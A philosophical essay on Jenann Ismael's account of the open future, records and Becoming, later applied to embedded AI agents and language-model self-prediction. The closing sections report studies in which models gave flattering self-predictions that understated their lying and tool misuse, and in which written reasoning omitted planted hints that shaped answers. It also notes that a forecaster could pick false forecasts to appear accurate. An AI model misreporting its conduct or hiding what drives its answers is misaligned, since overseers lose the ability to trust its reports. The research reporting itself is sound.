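Suppose a woman is deciding whether to walk across a beach or stay on the path beside it. A dog ran over the sand an hour ago and left paw prints, which she hasn't noticed.

To find out how the future depends on a person's choice, we start with the present macrostate and spread probability over the microstates that fit it. We then suppose that she decides to walk on the beach, and use the laws to calculate forward. In nearly all the resulting histories, she soon leaves footprints there. If we suppose instead that she decides to stay on the path, she almost never does.

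To find out how the past depends on her choice, we start in the same way but calculate backward, keeping only the histories that began with low entropy. The paw prints are there whether we suppose that she walks or that she stays, and in both cases nearly every history includes the dog. With made-up figures, the results might be:

| Event | Probability if she decides to walk | Probability if she decides to stay |
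|---|---|---|
| A dog ran across the beach an hour ago | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Her footprints are on the beach in ten minutes | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| A pregnant panda in China has a male cub | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If M is the present macrostate and PH is the Past Hypothesis, the first row means that

P(dog given M, PH, walk) = P(dog given M, PH, stay).

The paw prints screen off the dog's run from her decision. This holds even though she hasn't seen them, because the calculation uses what the world contains, not what she knows. "The Open Universe" gives only the forward half of this derivation. Ismael added the backward half in her 2025 reply.

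Ismael concludes that our power over the future and our knowledge of the past have the same source. The effects of an action are the records we can expect it to leave. Footprints fade sooner than a ditch or a house, but Ismael doesn't think they differ in kind. An intelligent agent chooses what to do by considering which of these records she wants.

As the panda example shows, much of the future doesn't depend on the woman's choice and is open to her only in the sense that she doesn't know it. The derivation also doesn't establish that the exact microscopic past is independent of her choice, because no record specifies where every particle was. Ismael's answer to the consequence argument relies on this limit, since it requires that some of those particles would have been elsewhere if the woman had chosen differently.

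Ismael leaves open whether records block all influence on the past or do so only for practical purposes. In her sketch, she asks how probable past events are given each choice, whereas Albert asks what would have been different if the person had chosen otherwise. She thinks this makes her version less vulnerable to counterexamples in which some past fact depends on a present action.

### The detective and the patient

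The same calculation can show how the detective who keeps changing suspects differs from the patient who keeps changing her mind. Suppose fibres from the butler's coat are under a carpet where nobody has looked. On the second day the detective suspects the husband, and on the third she suspects the butler. When we calculate backward from the present state, the butler is equally likely to be guilty whichever opinion we include in that state. Her opinion may well affect the future, including whether he goes to prison.

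The patient's chance of having the operation was 0.9 if she decided to have it and 0.05 if she didn't. No hidden record makes these figures equal, because the operation hasn't left any traces yet. An event is merely unknown to a person if its probability, given everything on record, is the same whatever she thinks or decides, and unsettled for her if that probability varies with her decision. More evidence would help the detective, but even a complete search of the hospital's files wouldn't tell the patient which figure applied.

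A critic could object that these probabilities exist only because we have ignored the exact microstate. Under determinism, that microstate and the laws allow only one outcome, and somebody who knew both would give the operation a probability of 0 or 1. Ismael replies that, under relativity, no agent's past light cone contains enough to fix the outcome, but this does little to answer the objection for a choice like the patient's.

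Ismael has a better answer when she explains why macrostates matter. Creatures like us perceive and act through records, which are macroscopic. At that level, the operation depends on the patient's decision, but the crime doesn't depend on the detective's suspicions. This dependence is real, and a doctor or a statistician could confirm it. But it doesn't show that the exact state of the world leaves open whether the operation will happen.

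### What Ismael means by Becoming

Penrose wrote that, of the arrows of time, the "most difficult to comprehend" was the feeling of relentless progression, in which potentialities seem to become actualities. Ismael calls this transformation Becoming. She claims that the world really is coming into being in the way a deliberating agent experiences it, and that physics gives us no reason to call that experience an illusion.

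Ismael argues that a patient's deliberation about whether to have an operation is a physical process that helps determine whether she has it. While she is making up her mind, the world itself is therefore on its way to one outcome or the other. We can't say that only her mind is undecided and the future is already finished, because her deliberation helps produce that future.

Each agent has her own sequence of decisions. Ismael isn't claiming that time itself flows or that the whole universe comes into being in step. Becoming doesn't require an event to change. At the start of a basketball tournament, many teams could win, and by the end only one has. These are views of the same event from before and after it.

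Ismael also objects to treating a view from outside the universe as the way things really are. She argues that a complete history would have to include the patient's deliberation, so it couldn't be independent of what the patient thinks. That is true, but something can depend on one of its parts and still be complete, as a bridge depends on its bolts. When Ismael writes that the universe is "incomplete" until the end of time, she needs the qualification "for us", which she sometimes leaves out.

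### Whether the past would be unsettled too

Zijian Zhu challenges this step in his commentary. In a phrase that Ismael quotes, he accuses her of sliding from "instability of representations to representations of instability". The patient's picture of the future keeps changing, but it doesn't follow that the future she is picturing is unsettled.

Ismael replies that she isn't inferring one kind of instability from the other. She says the two can't be separated, because the patient's picture helps bring about what it represents. Interference shows only that the operation depends on the patient's decision. Zhu's objection therefore succeeds against Ismael's strongest phrases but doesn't refute that dependence.

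Zhu also argues that Ismael's view would unsettle the past. People destroy old records and discover new ones, so if the past is fixed only because records of it are available, an event might become unsettled when somebody burns the last letter about it. Ismael replies that Zhu ties availability more closely to human abilities than she does. She counts a record as available if some physically possible process could extract the information, even if nobody has invented the instrument. Rocks, for example, contained evidence of their age long before anyone knew how to date them by their radioactivity.

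This resolves the case of the burnt letter, but it makes availability very broad. Under determinism, the exact state of all the particles in the world encodes the future as fully as the past. If measuring them all counted as possible, the present would also contain a record of the operation. So Ismael needs a limit that allows radioactive dating but excludes measuring the world's complete state, and she hasn't said what it is.

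A simpler reply is that losing the record of a past event makes us ignorant of it but gives us no influence over it. A trilobite's meal one morning may have left no trace that anyone could ever find. Even so, the woman's decision to walk on the beach doesn't make it more likely that the trilobite ate one thing rather than another. Records matter only when a choice and a past event would be correlated without them. Zhu's conclusion about the past therefore doesn't follow, even if Ismael's definition of availability is too broad.

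### Choosing a doughnut to have grown up in Berlin

Sometimes, though, a choice is correlated with the past. Price gives the example of a customer whose choice of doughnut is a sign that she grew up in Berlin. Suppose that a quarter of a shop's customers choose this doughnut, and that 60 per cent of them grew up in Berlin, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Across all customers the share is

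0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3.

An observer who sees the customer choose the doughnut should raise the probability that she grew up in Berlin from 0.3 to 0.6. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up there, even if she had forgotten where she grew up. If customers started ordering it for that reason, wherever they came from, about 30 per cent of them would have grown up in Berlin.

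Price thinks Ismael has explained why we can affect the future but not why we can't affect the past. A Berlin childhood is evidence that a customer will choose the doughnut, and choosing the doughnut is evidence of a Berlin childhood, so something has to break this link when the customer herself is choosing. Price's answer is that she deliberates before she acts. When we intervene on something, we replace its usual earlier causes and leave its later effects alone. If parents decide to raise a child in Berlin, the child may come to crave the doughnut, but if an experimenter induces the craving in an adult, we have no reason to expect that the adult grew up in Berlin.

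Price suggests that the direction would be reversed for an agent that deliberated on the other side of its actions. He borrows the philosopher Michael Dummett's picture of intelligent trees that watch a world running backward, where saplings shrink into pips and apples leap from the ground onto branches. We can at least imagine an agent like us acting in a simulation of such a world. Her power to affect things would then run against the thermodynamic arrow of her surroundings.

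Ismael replies that real agents are part of the world they act on. The model agent of Shrapnel and colleagues uses up free energy as it learns, so its internal arrow has to agree with the thermodynamic one. Evolution also produced deliberation because creatures could use records to guide their behaviour. Rovelli adds that natural selection explains why creatures act for the sake of later results, and that this explanation requires only an entropy gradient. The account therefore avoids the circularity of assuming an open future to explain why agents try to influence it.

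This explains why we never meet a reversed agent, but not what is wrong with the customer's plan. The backward calculation explains that better. A childhood in Berlin leaves other traces, such as school registers and the chemistry of a person's teeth. Once we include them in the present state, we learn nothing more about where she grew up from her choice of doughnut.

But suppose the only remaining trace of her childhood is a feature of her brain too faint to count as a record until it inclines her to choose the doughnut. Then nothing screens her childhood off from her choice. To explain why she still can't choose her childhood, we have to add, as Price does, that a choice made in order to affect it wouldn't carry the usual information about it. Price has therefore found a real but narrow gap in Ismael's derivation. Ismael can fill it without giving anything up, because she already holds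 that deliberating agents may set aside evidence about what they are likely to choose. After corresponding with Price, she also came to see the point of his emphasis on the agent's own direction in time. This emphasis discourages people from projecting that direction onto the world, and it leaves room for theories in which influence runs backward at the quantum level.

### More records or a different kind of relation

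Braddon-Mitchell and Miller doubt that records can explain how differently we experience the past and the future. The Past Hypothesis implies that there are more records of the past than equivalent traces of the future, which is a difference of degree. There could be creatures that seemed to remember both but remembered much more of the past. To us, though, the future seems different in kind. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think the limits of self-prediction may also be only a matter of degree, since people can't reconstruct their pasts in complete detail either.

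Ismael accepts that interference doesn't explain everything about how we experience time. She could have said more, because the beach example doesn't depend on how much anyone knows. A woman may know more about next year's eclipses than about what she had for lunch a month ago, but she still can't change the lunch. In the beach example, the decision raised the probability of footprints from 0.01 to 0.97 and didn't change the probability of the dog's run. If records turn out to block influence on the past only approximately, then the difference between our influence on the past and on the future is also, strictly, one of degree. But an influence too small for anyone to detect or use would in practice be the same as none.

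Braddon-Mitchell and Miller are right that psychologists would have to determine whether this difference causes the feeling that the future is open. They also cite research in which people differed in how strongly they agreed that time seems to pass, so the experience Ismael wants to explain may be less universal than she assumes.

### Seeing time from no particular point of view

Hoerl (2023), in *The Flow of time*, asks whether Ismael's account captures Becoming at all, since it is mainly about what an agent can't predict. He suggests that agents need the idea of Becoming for a simpler reason: to act is to bring something into existence, and what we have brought about stays done. He quotes Dryden's version of Horace, in which a man is happy to have lived today because "Not Heaven itself upon the past has power". The man doesn't care what traces the day has left, and somebody planning the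 perfect crime wants the deed done but hopes to leave no traces.

The criminal isn't much of a problem for Ismael's account, since a burglar who wipes the door handle is choosing his actions with close attention to the traces they will leave. Dryden's man is harder to fit into it. Her derivation explains why nothing he does tomorrow can undo today, but he values the day itself rather than any record of it.

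Hoerl's larger worry is about what Bernard Williams called an absolute conception of reality, a description from no particular point of view that reconciles them all. If Becoming were only a matter of perspective, such a description should be possible. But Becoming seems to mean that things in time themselves change, which no such description could include. And if believing in Becoming is part of thinking of oneself as an agent, agents can't give up that belief, because even judging Becoming to be an illusion is something an agent does. Hoerl suspects that we can prove neither that Becoming is real nor that it isn't.

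Ismael replies that people reconcile points of view in time every day. Somebody looks forward to a concert for months, is tense during it, and enjoys the memory afterwards. She easily understands that these are three attitudes to one concert. The concert doesn't change, and her perspective changes only in the sense that it is different at different times. We can therefore have an absolute conception that reconciles these perspectives. But because of interference, we can't have an absolute conception in the sense of a complete and accurate list of all the facts.

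The concert example answers Hoerl's charge that Becoming conflicts with an absolute conception. But this answer makes Becoming look modest, since somebody who believes that all events are equally real and that nothing flows could accept everything Ismael says about the concert. Her point about the complete list is weaker. The computer that couldn't correctly predict its own screen shows that a system inside the world can't always produce such a list, but not that the list would be false or unfinished if somebody else could write it.

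In her commentary, Natalja Deng presents this modesty as a strength. She starts from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart's two ways of ordering events. In the A-series, events change from future to present to past, while in the B-series they are only earlier or later than one another, and these relations never change. Philosophers have long argued about which series describes time as it really is.

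According to Ismael, Deng suggests that the A-series and the B-series both grew out of something more basic. Physics describes the relations between events that are the same from every perspective, which Deng calls "pre-B". A person has a succession of views from particular moments in her life, which Deng calls "pre-A". We need both, and they don't conflict, because each life is part of the world that physics describes. This is the easiest version of Ismael's view to defend, since it doesn't require us to add a fact about time flowing or to conclude that our experience is mistaken.

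Deng ends by asking why the sense of being part of the universe should be "relentless", and how it is still an arrow. Ismael admits that she can't give a very sharp answer. Records provide part of an answer, because each of a person's later views contains traces of earlier ones, but not the other way round, and this gives the views a directed order. Records don't explain why the person should feel carried along from one view to the next, and that feeling was a large part of what Penrose found so hard to understand.

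## Artificial systems that predict their own actions

Cosmologists can usually ignore that they are part of the universe they describe. Ismael remarks in "The Open Universe" that people trying to program a general artificial intelligence can't ignore that the computer is part of the world, because its actions are among the things that happen there. Her example is a computer that can't correctly answer whether it is about to display "no".

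Ismael thinks a machine that acts has to anticipate the effects of its own outputs so that it can use them. Programmers who only want a store of facts will try to suppress questions about those effects. In a footnote to her 2019 paper, she imagines a robot that has to move among other objects without getting hit. Suppose the chance of a collision is 0.9 if the robot stays where it is and 0.05 if it steps aside. The robot can't predict whether the object will hit it without first predicting its own choice, so it should choose the movement that makes a collision least likely.

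To follow this advice, the robot has to work out what each movement would lead to, including the movements it won't make. These consequences are hard to define for a machine that knows its own program. In another footnote, Ismael refers readers to two reports on such difficulties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. She doesn't discuss the reports, so applying her account to the agents they describe is an inference from her work.

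### Agents that are smaller than their world

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a model of an ideal artificial agent, in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power. It is also separate from the world it acts on, receiving observations and rewards through one channel and sending actions through another.

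Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks how to define the corresponding tasks for an agent that has to learn about, and achieve its goals in, a world that contains it. Scaling AIXI down doesn't help. Suppose a smaller version considers only programs that run for at most a million steps between observations. Going through them all takes the agent more than a million steps, so any world that contains the agent must also run for more than a million steps. The agent therefore assigns zero probability to every world it could be in.

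Soares illustrates the second task with a box of ten prizes. An agent can take one prize easily, or take all ten by solving a very demanding computational problem. But the box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. If we vary only the agent's output, taking all ten looks ten times better, because we ignore the heat the agent would give off while computing that output. Soares asks what it means, in a deterministic world, to say what "would happen" if the agent produced an output that it doesn't produce. Ismael faces the same question about a patient who might have refused an operation.

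*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that can rewrite its own program. The agent has a default action, and takes a different one only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose it considers installing a new version of itself that works in the same way. The natural argument for doing so is that the new version will act only on what it proves, and that whatever it proves is true. But Gödel showed that a consistent mathematical system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that everything it proves is true. As a result, the agent can't approve even an obviously harmless rewrite.

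If we add an axiom that the new version's proofs are trustworthy, the agent can reason itself into doing nothing. Fallenstein and Soares imagine that its goal is to press a button at some time. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button today, then tomorrow it will either press it or have proved that it will press it later. It concludes that it will press the button eventually either way, so it needn't do so today. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

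One partial remedy is for the agent to start with a strong proof system and let each new version use a slightly weaker one, whose proofs the stronger system can show to be reliable. An agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Another partial remedy allows endless rewriting if the agent only needs to trust claims that something holds at every step, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by step n". The claim that it will eventually press the button isn't of this kind, because no amount of waiting could refute it.

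Ismael's account suggests that the agent's mistake is to use a forecast of its later decision in place of a decision. Pippa would make the same mistake if she relied on her prediction instead of deciding. But a programmer would still need to know which proofs the agent may rely on.

### Proving that ten dollars is worth nothing

An agent can get into trouble over a single choice, without rewriting anything. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe one that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The world is a short program that pays the agent whatever it takes. The agent knows both programs, and spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

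if the agent takes $5 it gets x, and if the agent takes $10 it gets y,

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes $5, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take $10. The reason involves the logician's "if", which makes "if A, then B" true whenever A is false. For example, "If seven is even, the moon is made of cheese" is true in this sense. Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10 it gets $0."

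1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes $5.
3. The world pays it $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10, which makes the second half true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much by examining the two programs.
6. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.
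7. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes $5.

Everything the agent proves is true. It makes P true by acting on it, so thinking for longer won't reveal an error. This is an awkward case of what Ismael calls positive interference. She assumes that an agent faced with several self-fulfilling answers will choose the one whose effects it likes best. The five-and-ten agent tries to compare the effects, but its comparison helps make itself true.

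An agent that uses probabilities faces a related difficulty. To work out what to expect if it takes $10, it divides the probability that it takes $10 and gets a given sum by the probability that it takes $10. If it is certain that it won't take $10, it has to divide zero by zero.

The example of choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill is interesting because people manage to take the $10, even when they know beforehand that they will, and nobody can say exactly what they are doing right. Demski and Garrabrant aren't worried that future machines will keep choosing the $5 bill.

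### Repairs that leave something out

The agent above takes $5 when it finds a certain proof, and $10 by default. We could treat the two bills more fairly by having the agent look for the shortest proof about what they pay, and then take whichever bill pays more according to that proof. In this simple world it would take $10, because it can easily prove that each bill pays its face value. But if we replace the world with a more complicated program that does the same thing, that proof gets longer, while the misleading proof hardly grows because it bypasses the added complications.

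Another idea is to make sure the agent is never certain of what it will do, perhaps because its hardware might fail. Then it no longer divides by zero, but the results may still be absurd. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that it is working properly, in which case it always takes $5 and gets $5. There is a 1 per cent chance that it is faulty, in which case it grabs a bill at random and damages it, so that it ends up with $1 on average. Its expectations are

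if it takes $10: $1

if it takes $5: (0.99 × 5 + 0.005 × 1) / 0.995 = $4.98

Taking $10 would be a sure sign of a fault, so the agent takes $5, which makes it even more confident that it is working properly.

We could also force the agent to choose at random now and then. Sooner or later it would take $10 and learn what that pays. For this to work, the agent mustn't be able to predict when it is about to choose at random, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This rule would build a counterpredictive device into the agent. For Ismael, the ability to defy a prediction is a sign of an open future. Here it also keeps the agent from concluding that its other options are impossible.

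But an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer may overlook one random theft, so the agent learns to expect a gain from stealing. If it then adopted a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see this in the program and not hire it. The results differ because the interviewer responds to the action's usual causes, which are absent when the agent explores at random.

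### Whether a free variable is a repair

Ismael's advice to treat one's decision as a free variable solves the five-and-ten problem. We can replace each call to the agent's program in the world's program with a blank, then fill it with either 5 or 10. The world pays $5 if we fill in 5 and $10 if we fill in 10. The misleading proof no longer works because it relied on the fact that the agent takes $5, which the blank removes.

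The difficulty is knowing where to put the blank. Demski and Garrabrant point out that once we can imagine putting different agents into the same problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". We can do this because we look at the problem from outside. For the box with the thermometer, a blank for the agent's output is too small, because it leaves out the heat. If the world also contains a copy of the agent, it isn't clear whether we need one blank or two.

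Treating one's act as a free variable therefore solves the problem if the agent already knows which parts of the world depend on its choice. Otherwise, it mostly describes the problem without solving it. People usually have a rough idea of what depends on them, which may be why Ismael's advice seems natural.

The woman deciding whether to walk on the beach had another advantage. We calculated what each choice would lead to using only the large-scale state of the world, which was compatible with both choices. The five-and-ten agent knows its exact program, which is compatible with only one. So Ismael's method seems to need the agent to be ignorant of some fine detail in order to have two options to compare. Human beings meet this condition because none of them know the state of every neuron, but programmers can't assume that an artificial agent will always lack such detailed knowledge of itself.

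### Agents that learn what they are like

An agent could also learn about itself from experience, as it learns about everything else. Catt and colleagues proposed an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain that it has one set of weighted hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. AIXI plans everything it will ever do. Self-AIXI considers only its next action, and assumes that it will then behave as its model of itself predicts. It takes the action a with the highest value of

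Q(a) = expected reward from a now + expected later reward if it then acts as predicted,

where later rewards may count for less.

Suppose a delivery robot can turn left and earn 3 points, or turn right towards a shelf. At the shelf, it can pick up a parcel worth 10 points or drive past for 0. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to picking up the parcel, turning right is worth 5 points, so it turns right. At the shelf, it compares 10 with 0 and picks up the parcel, whatever it had predicted. Next time, it will assign a higher probability to picking up the parcel.

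The robot uses predictions about its later choices but not about the one it is making. Ramsey and Joyce make the same distinction for human beings, and Ismael's exercise example fits it. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Self-AIXI arguably also describes human planning, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

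If the robot initially assigns a probability of only 0.2 to picking up the parcel, turning right is worth just 2 points. It turns left every time, so it never gets evidence that it would have picked up the parcel. Catt and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, but *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to collect the right data.

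Meulemans and colleagues go further and give the agent a single set of hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent. They describe several ways for the agent to choose its actions. An agent using the "embedded best response" ignores its predictions about itself and plans all its later actions. A "one-step planner" chooses only its present action and relies on those predictions for its later ones, as Self-AIXI does.

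| Agent | What it predicts about itself | How this affects its choice | Does its present action tell it about its environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Nothing | Not at all | No |
| Self-AIXI | Which policy it follows | It assumes that it will act as predicted after this action | No |
| Embedded best response | Its actions, as part of the universe | Not at all | Yes |
| One-step planner | Its actions, as part of the universe | It assumes that it will act as predicted after this action | Yes |

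Meulemans and colleagues require an embedded agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability, to avoid dividing by zero. The agent can meet this "grain of uncertainty" condition by including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random. The condition is much like the weak version of the ban on self-prediction, which rules out only certainty about one's choice.

### What the agent comes to know

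The main theorem about prediction requires a "grain of truth", which means roughly that the agent's hypotheses give some weight to the universe it is actually in. If they do, its predictions of both its own actions and its observations almost certainly converge on the true probabilities.

For example, suppose an agent in fact always turns right. It begins by giving this hypothesis a weight of 0.01, and gives 0.99 to the hypothesis that it turns left or right at random. Each right turn is twice as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second. After n right turns, the weight of the first is

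0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ).

After ten turns this is 0.91, and the agent expects to turn right again with a probability of about 0.96. After twenty turns it is almost certain.

An agent that uses the embedded best response can therefore know almost exactly what it is about to do and still choose by comparing its options. The comparison makes the forecast correct, but the agent never consults the forecast when comparing, so its self-prediction is uncoupled, like Pippa's thought over tea. This supports the idea that a deliberator may ignore evidence about what she will choose. It counts against Ismael's stronger suggestion that anyone who can act on her beliefs cannot form stable beliefs about what she will do, because an agent with no tendency to defy its own forecasts can form them.

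Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices, though. The agent that expected $4.98 from the smaller bill gave a weight of 0.99 to a universe in which it takes $5 and gets $5. That is what happens, so it predicts its observations and actions accurately. It is wrong only about what would have happened if it had taken the $10, and it never tests that. Adding hypotheses would help only if the agent gave enough weight to ones in which it takes the $10 and gets $10.

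It is also hard for an agent to have a grain of truth about itself. Its behaviour depends on its hypotheses, so adding its actual behaviour to those hypotheses may change what it does. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Catt and colleagues had not shown that Self-AIXI's hypotheses include its own policy. Two groups filled this gap in 2025 with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle.

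Such an oracle can avoid contradiction even when a program does the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose the program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because always answering yes would make the program always output 0, and always answering no would make it always output 1. The oracle therefore has to answer at random, with yes and no equally likely. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and since neither output is more likely, neither answer is wrong. Randomness provides the middle value that Ismael's box with two lights lacked. No real computer could be a reflective oracle, but an ordinary program can approximate some of them more and more closely, though it can never tell how close it is.

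### Choosing as if between universes

An embedded agent can also learn about the rest of the world from its own choice. Suppose two players must each cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Someone who takes the other player's choice as given should defect, because defecting gets them 2 more points if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects.

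If the other player is an exact copy of the agent, the agent should expect the copy to choose whatever it chooses. It therefore compares 3 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. If it thinks the other player will match its choice with probability q, cooperating earns an average of 3q points and defecting earns an average of q + 5(1 − q), so it should cooperate if q is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71.

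Meulemans and colleagues preferred to have the agent treat its choice as evidence about the other player, rather than as an intervention in Pearl's sense, from which it would learn nothing about that player. Treating the choice as evidence makes cooperation possible. It also fits today's AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and don't easily calculate the effects of interventions.

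Ismael's advice to condition on one's decision seems to favour cooperating with the copy too. But it would also seem to favour choosing Price's doughnut to have grown up in Berlin. The link between the doughnut and a Berlin childhood disappears once customers choose for that reason, whereas the link between the agent's choice and the copy's survives because the copy reasons as the agent does. Ismael would need to add to her account to settle whether the copy's choice is among the things that depend on the agent.

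If every hypothesis is deterministic, each describes a complete history that includes everything the agent will do. When the agent considers an action, it sets aside the histories in which it does something else. A one-step planner then takes the action whose remaining histories have the highest expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues write that such agents "act as if their actions decide which universe they live in".

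Compatibilists may recognise in this model Hoefer's answer to the consequence argument, which is that a different choice would have meant a slightly different past. The model makes precise one part of this answer, that an agent can believe a single complete history is true, include its own choice in that history, and still have a sensible way to choose. An incompatibilist can reply that the agent was always going to make that choice, and the words "as if" leave room for this reply.

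### Forecasts that change the data

Many artificial systems make forecasts but don't choose actions. Their forecasts can still change what happens, because people act on them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of this in 2020 and called it performative prediction.

Suppose a bank charges borrowers more interest the likelier they seem to default, and the extra interest makes them likelier to default. If the predicted rate is p, the actual rate is

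0.1 + 0.5p.

If the bank predicts 60 per cent, 40 per cent of the borrowers default. If it keeps retraining its system on the latest result, its predictions approach 20 per cent, just as the pollster's forecasts approached 50, and a prediction of 20 per cent is correct. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. They proved that repeated retraining leads to one if the forecast affects the data weakly enough. How weak the effect must be depends on how the system scores its errors. In this example, an extra point of predicted risk must add less than one point of actual risk.

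A stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest errors. Here a default counts as 1, a repayment counts as 0, and the error is the average squared difference between the outcome and the forecast.

| Forecast | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.28 |

The false forecast of 0 per cent has a smaller error than the true forecast of 20 per cent. It keeps interest low, so more borrowers repay and there is less uncertainty about each of them. A system that took its own influence into account and chose forecasts only to minimize this error would therefore announce 0 per cent.

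Ismael says that someone who wants pure knowledge should keep their own activity out of the picture, whereas an agent should exploit it. This example shows that a forecaster whose only goal is accuracy can become an agent just by learning that its forecasts affect how accurate it can be. Here the effect happens to benefit the borrowers, but with different numbers the system might be most accurate if it made nearly all of them default.

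### Language models and their own answers

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. If it always picks the most likely word, we can predict its answer almost perfectly by running a second copy on the same text. But if we add the prediction to the text, the model is responding to a different text and may give a different answer. The same was true of the chess program that ran a copy of itself. In experiments on self-prediction, the prediction is therefore coupled only if the model sees it before acting.

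Binder and colleagues did the best-known early experiment, *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, although both were trained on the first model's behaviour. The researchers found this advantage on simple tasks but could not reproduce it on more complex ones. The model made its predictions in one conversation and acted in another, so the predictions could not affect the actions.

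*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result as a sign that the model has access to information about itself that its behaviour doesn't reveal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests more cautiously that the model has the advantage of using its own learned concepts but need not be aware of how it processes anything. The second interpretation seems safer. A woman might imagine a film, notice whether she likes it, and so predict her own taste better than a friend could, without knowing why she likes it.

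Other results from the same period are less favourable to self-knowledge. Laine and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when two rules fitted a situation equally well, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which they would use. These questions were also about hypothetical cases, so the predictions were presumably uncoupled from the models' actions. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. This tested self-knowledge about language, and there was no later action for a prediction to affect.

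*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes two tests that are closer to Ismael's subject. In one, a model predicts the first, second or third word of the answer it would normally give to a question. In the other, it reads an ethical dilemma and predicts how a "future version" of itself will decide after reasoning step by step, without doing that reasoning now. Pippa did roughly the same when she predicted how her deliberation would end. In both tests, "you" refers to another run of the same program, so the prediction is uncoupled unless somebody copies it into that run. Copying it would make the first test trivial, because the model could begin its answer with the word it had predicted.

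In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar reported a broader test in *Strangers to Themselves*. They used nine evaluations to measure how often models did things such as give in to pressure, misuse a tool or lie, then asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between the predicted and actual rates was only 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but was 0.28 when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did.

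Larger models were not better at predicting their own behaviour in particular. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly led the models to give more flattering answers that understated their harmful behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured the predicted rates separately, so these predictions seem to have been uncoupled too.

Ismael's ship needs a map that shows both the coastline and the ship's own position. If Blandfort and Pawar are right, today's language models have a fair map of how AI assistants behave but can't reliably locate themselves on it, at least when asked. This may not make them less self-governing, because a model might use information about itself when it acts that it doesn't report when questioned, just as people can catch a ball without being able to say how.

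Blandfort and Pawar also trained a model on the record of its own behaviour. It learned to make some narrow predictions about itself, but the training changed the behaviour it was learning to predict. Like the bank, they could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, and the predictions might eventually match the behaviour. But they might not, because each round of training could change the behaviour more than it improved the predictions.

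In ordinary use, models that reason in writing before they answer come closest to making coupled predictions. If such a model writes that it will choose the first option, it reads those words before it chooses. Evidence suggests that this written reasoning is not a bottleneck in the way the patient's decision is, because some things affect the answer without passing through it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a question, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The hints must often have affected the answer without appearing in the text, much as mood and hunger can bypass a person's decision.

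Experimenters could study coupling directly by showing a model a forecast of its choice and then letting it choose, repeating this with a forecast of each option. A model that chose the same option every time would be indifferent to forecasts. One that always chose something other than the forecast option would be a counterpredictive device, which anyone can create by instructing a model to do the opposite of what is forecast. A model that always followed the forecast would never make a false prediction about itself, but it would have the weakness, described by Demski and Garrabrant, that whoever wrote the forecast could decide what the model did.
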